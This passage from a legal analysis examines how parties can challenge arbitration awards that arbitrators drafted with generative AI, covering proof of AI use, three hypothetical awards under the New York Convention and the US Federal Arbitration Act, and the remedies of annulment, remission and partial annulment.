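Statements from outside the record are more useful, because they can support a challenge whether or not AI produced them. If the chair in the pump dispute writes that the port has a history of storm closures, and nobody said so in the case, the seller can complain that it had no chance to respond, without proving where the sentence came from. LaPaglia's lawyer used the remark about Roblox mainly as proof of AI use, so the argument relied on a guess about authorship instead of the checkable fact that the remark was outside the record. A complaint that LaPaglia had no chance to respond might also have failed, though, because the remark was marginal to the result.

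Omissions deserve the same attention as outside facts, and a party can demonstrate either by comparing the award with the file. LaPaglia said that the arbitrator had forgotten his separate claim about a defective game, even though he had testified about it and Valve had cross-examined him. His lawyer blamed the joint hearing, but a forgotten claim would also be consistent with an arbitrator who worked from a faulty summary.

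Logs would be the most direct evidence, but only if the arbitrator kept them honestly. A missing log proves nothing unless the parties or the tribunal agreed to keep one. If they did, its absence breaches the agreed procedure, and a court could more reasonably infer that oversight failed.

A party could also ask the arbitrator, but the secrecy of deliberations makes this difficult, and under some rules, including those of the AAA's AI Arbitrator, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness. The Singapore judges had no evidence about what had happened within the tribunal. They remarked that if the other two arbitrators did not know about the copying, it was hard to see how they could have missed the errors when they read the draft. The criticism is fair, but it is an inference the judges made without hearing from those arbitrators.

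The secrecy of deliberations should not protect every answer. Asking an arbitrator why they rejected a storm defence would reveal the deliberations, but asking whether they used a generative tool on the reasons and opened the judgments they cited would reveal almost nothing about how they weighed the case. Justice Sheehan noted that the duty of secrecy exists partly to ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrators' opinion. An arbitrator who used that duty to hide that someone else had formed the opinion would defeat its purpose.

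Losing parties might send such questions after every award. A court could limit this by first requiring an objective sign of trouble, such as an invented authority, an overlooked claim or a fact from outside the record. The arbitrator could then answer a few factual questions in writing. This would not detect delegation to AI that left no such sign, but neither would any other method that respects the secrecy of deliberations.

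### Three hypothetical awards

Suppose the tribunal in the pump dispute orders the seller to pay 3.6 million dollars. The seller resists, either under the New York Convention in a country where it has assets or, if the arbitration took place in the United States, under section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act. The table compares three versions of the award. Courts have rarely considered these arguments, so the entries are informed guesses.

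| Version of the award | Best argument under the Convention | Best argument under the US Act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasons on the storm rest on invented judgments | The procedure was not the one agreed; the seller had no chance to answer the invented law | The arbitrators exceeded their powers | Legal error alone is not a ground |
| The tribunal signed an accurate AI draft unread | The chosen arbitrators did not decide; nobody considered the seller's case | Exceeded powers, or misbehaviour that harmed the seller's rights | Proof |
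| The tribunal decided personally, then used AI to draft despite an agreed ban | The procedure departed from the parties' agreement | Exceeded powers, if the ban was in the contract | The breach probably changed nothing |

The seller could use the Quebec reasoning to challenge the award over the invented judgments, because the Convention has a very similar ground for departures from the agreed procedure. The challenge would be harder in an American court. Federal courts in California vacate an award under the "exceeded powers" ground only if it is completely irrational or shows a manifest disregard of the law, which judges usually take to mean that the arbitrator knew the law and ignored it. An arbitrator who believed an invented judgment was real was careless but did not knowingly ignore the law. The seller would do better to argue, as LaPaglia did, that the contract required a decision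 by an arbitrator.

The unread award involves the worst breach but would normally survive, because the seller would never find out. Suppose that a year later a former assistant produces an email in which the chair says she has not had time to open the file. The Model Law's three-month limit for setting the award aside has passed, as has the American limit, but the seller can still resist enforcement abroad under the Convention. The buyer will reply that the draft was accurate and that a review would have changed nothing. This argument has some force under the Quebec test, which considers the effect on the award. A Singapore court would give it less weight, because it focuses on the integrity of the process and asks only whether a proper hearing could reasonably have made a difference.

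The award drafted despite the ban is the mildest failure, but it fits the wording of the Convention most easily, because the parties agreed on a procedure and the tribunal departed from it. The seller's argument is weaker if the ban appeared only in the tribunal's own procedural order, because it is then less clear that the parties agreed to it. Most courts would probably enforce the award anyway, since under the Convention a court "may" refuse enforcement but does not have to, and the Quebec judgment allows enforcement despite breaches that do not affect the integrity of the process. Still, a strict ban in the contract gives the losing party an argument against enforcement.

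Public policy is probably the weakest ground for all three, though it seems the natural one. If a court looks only at the result, as the Quebec judge did, an order to pay for late pumps does not offend public policy. The losing party in Singapore also pleaded public policy, but the judges decided the case without it.

### Remedies after an award

The Quebec court annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. That is the right remedy when the arbitrator did not decide the case. If the court had sent the case back to him, he would have had a strong incentive to find real authorities for the result he had already signed, and nobody could have told whether he had reconsidered.

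Sending an award back to the tribunal makes more sense for a limited mistake. Under the Model Law, a court can pause a setting-aside application so that the tribunal can remove the defect. In Singapore, sending an award back is an alternative to setting it aside, so the parties have to ask for it early. The winners in the railway case asked the appeal court to send the award back, but it was too late because the lower court had already annulled it.

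A court can also annul part of an award. The Singapore judges would normally do this when a breach affects only a separate issue. If the invented judgments in the pump award concern only the rate of interest, the seller should still have to pay for the lost profits. In the railway case the copying affected the whole award, so the judges refused to divide it. If an AI drafted all the reasons, the same difficulty would arise, even if the visible errors were all in one chapter.

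These remedies have little direct effect on the arbitrator. The health authority in Quebec had done nothing wrong, but it lost its award, presumably has to pay the court costs, and faces a second arbitration about events that began in 2019. The winner therefore has nearly as much reason as the loser to check the tribunal's citations as soon as the award arrives. If it finds an invented judgment, however, it has few good options. The tribunal could still correct a mistyped reference to a real case as a clerical error, but replacing an invented judgment means changing the reasons.
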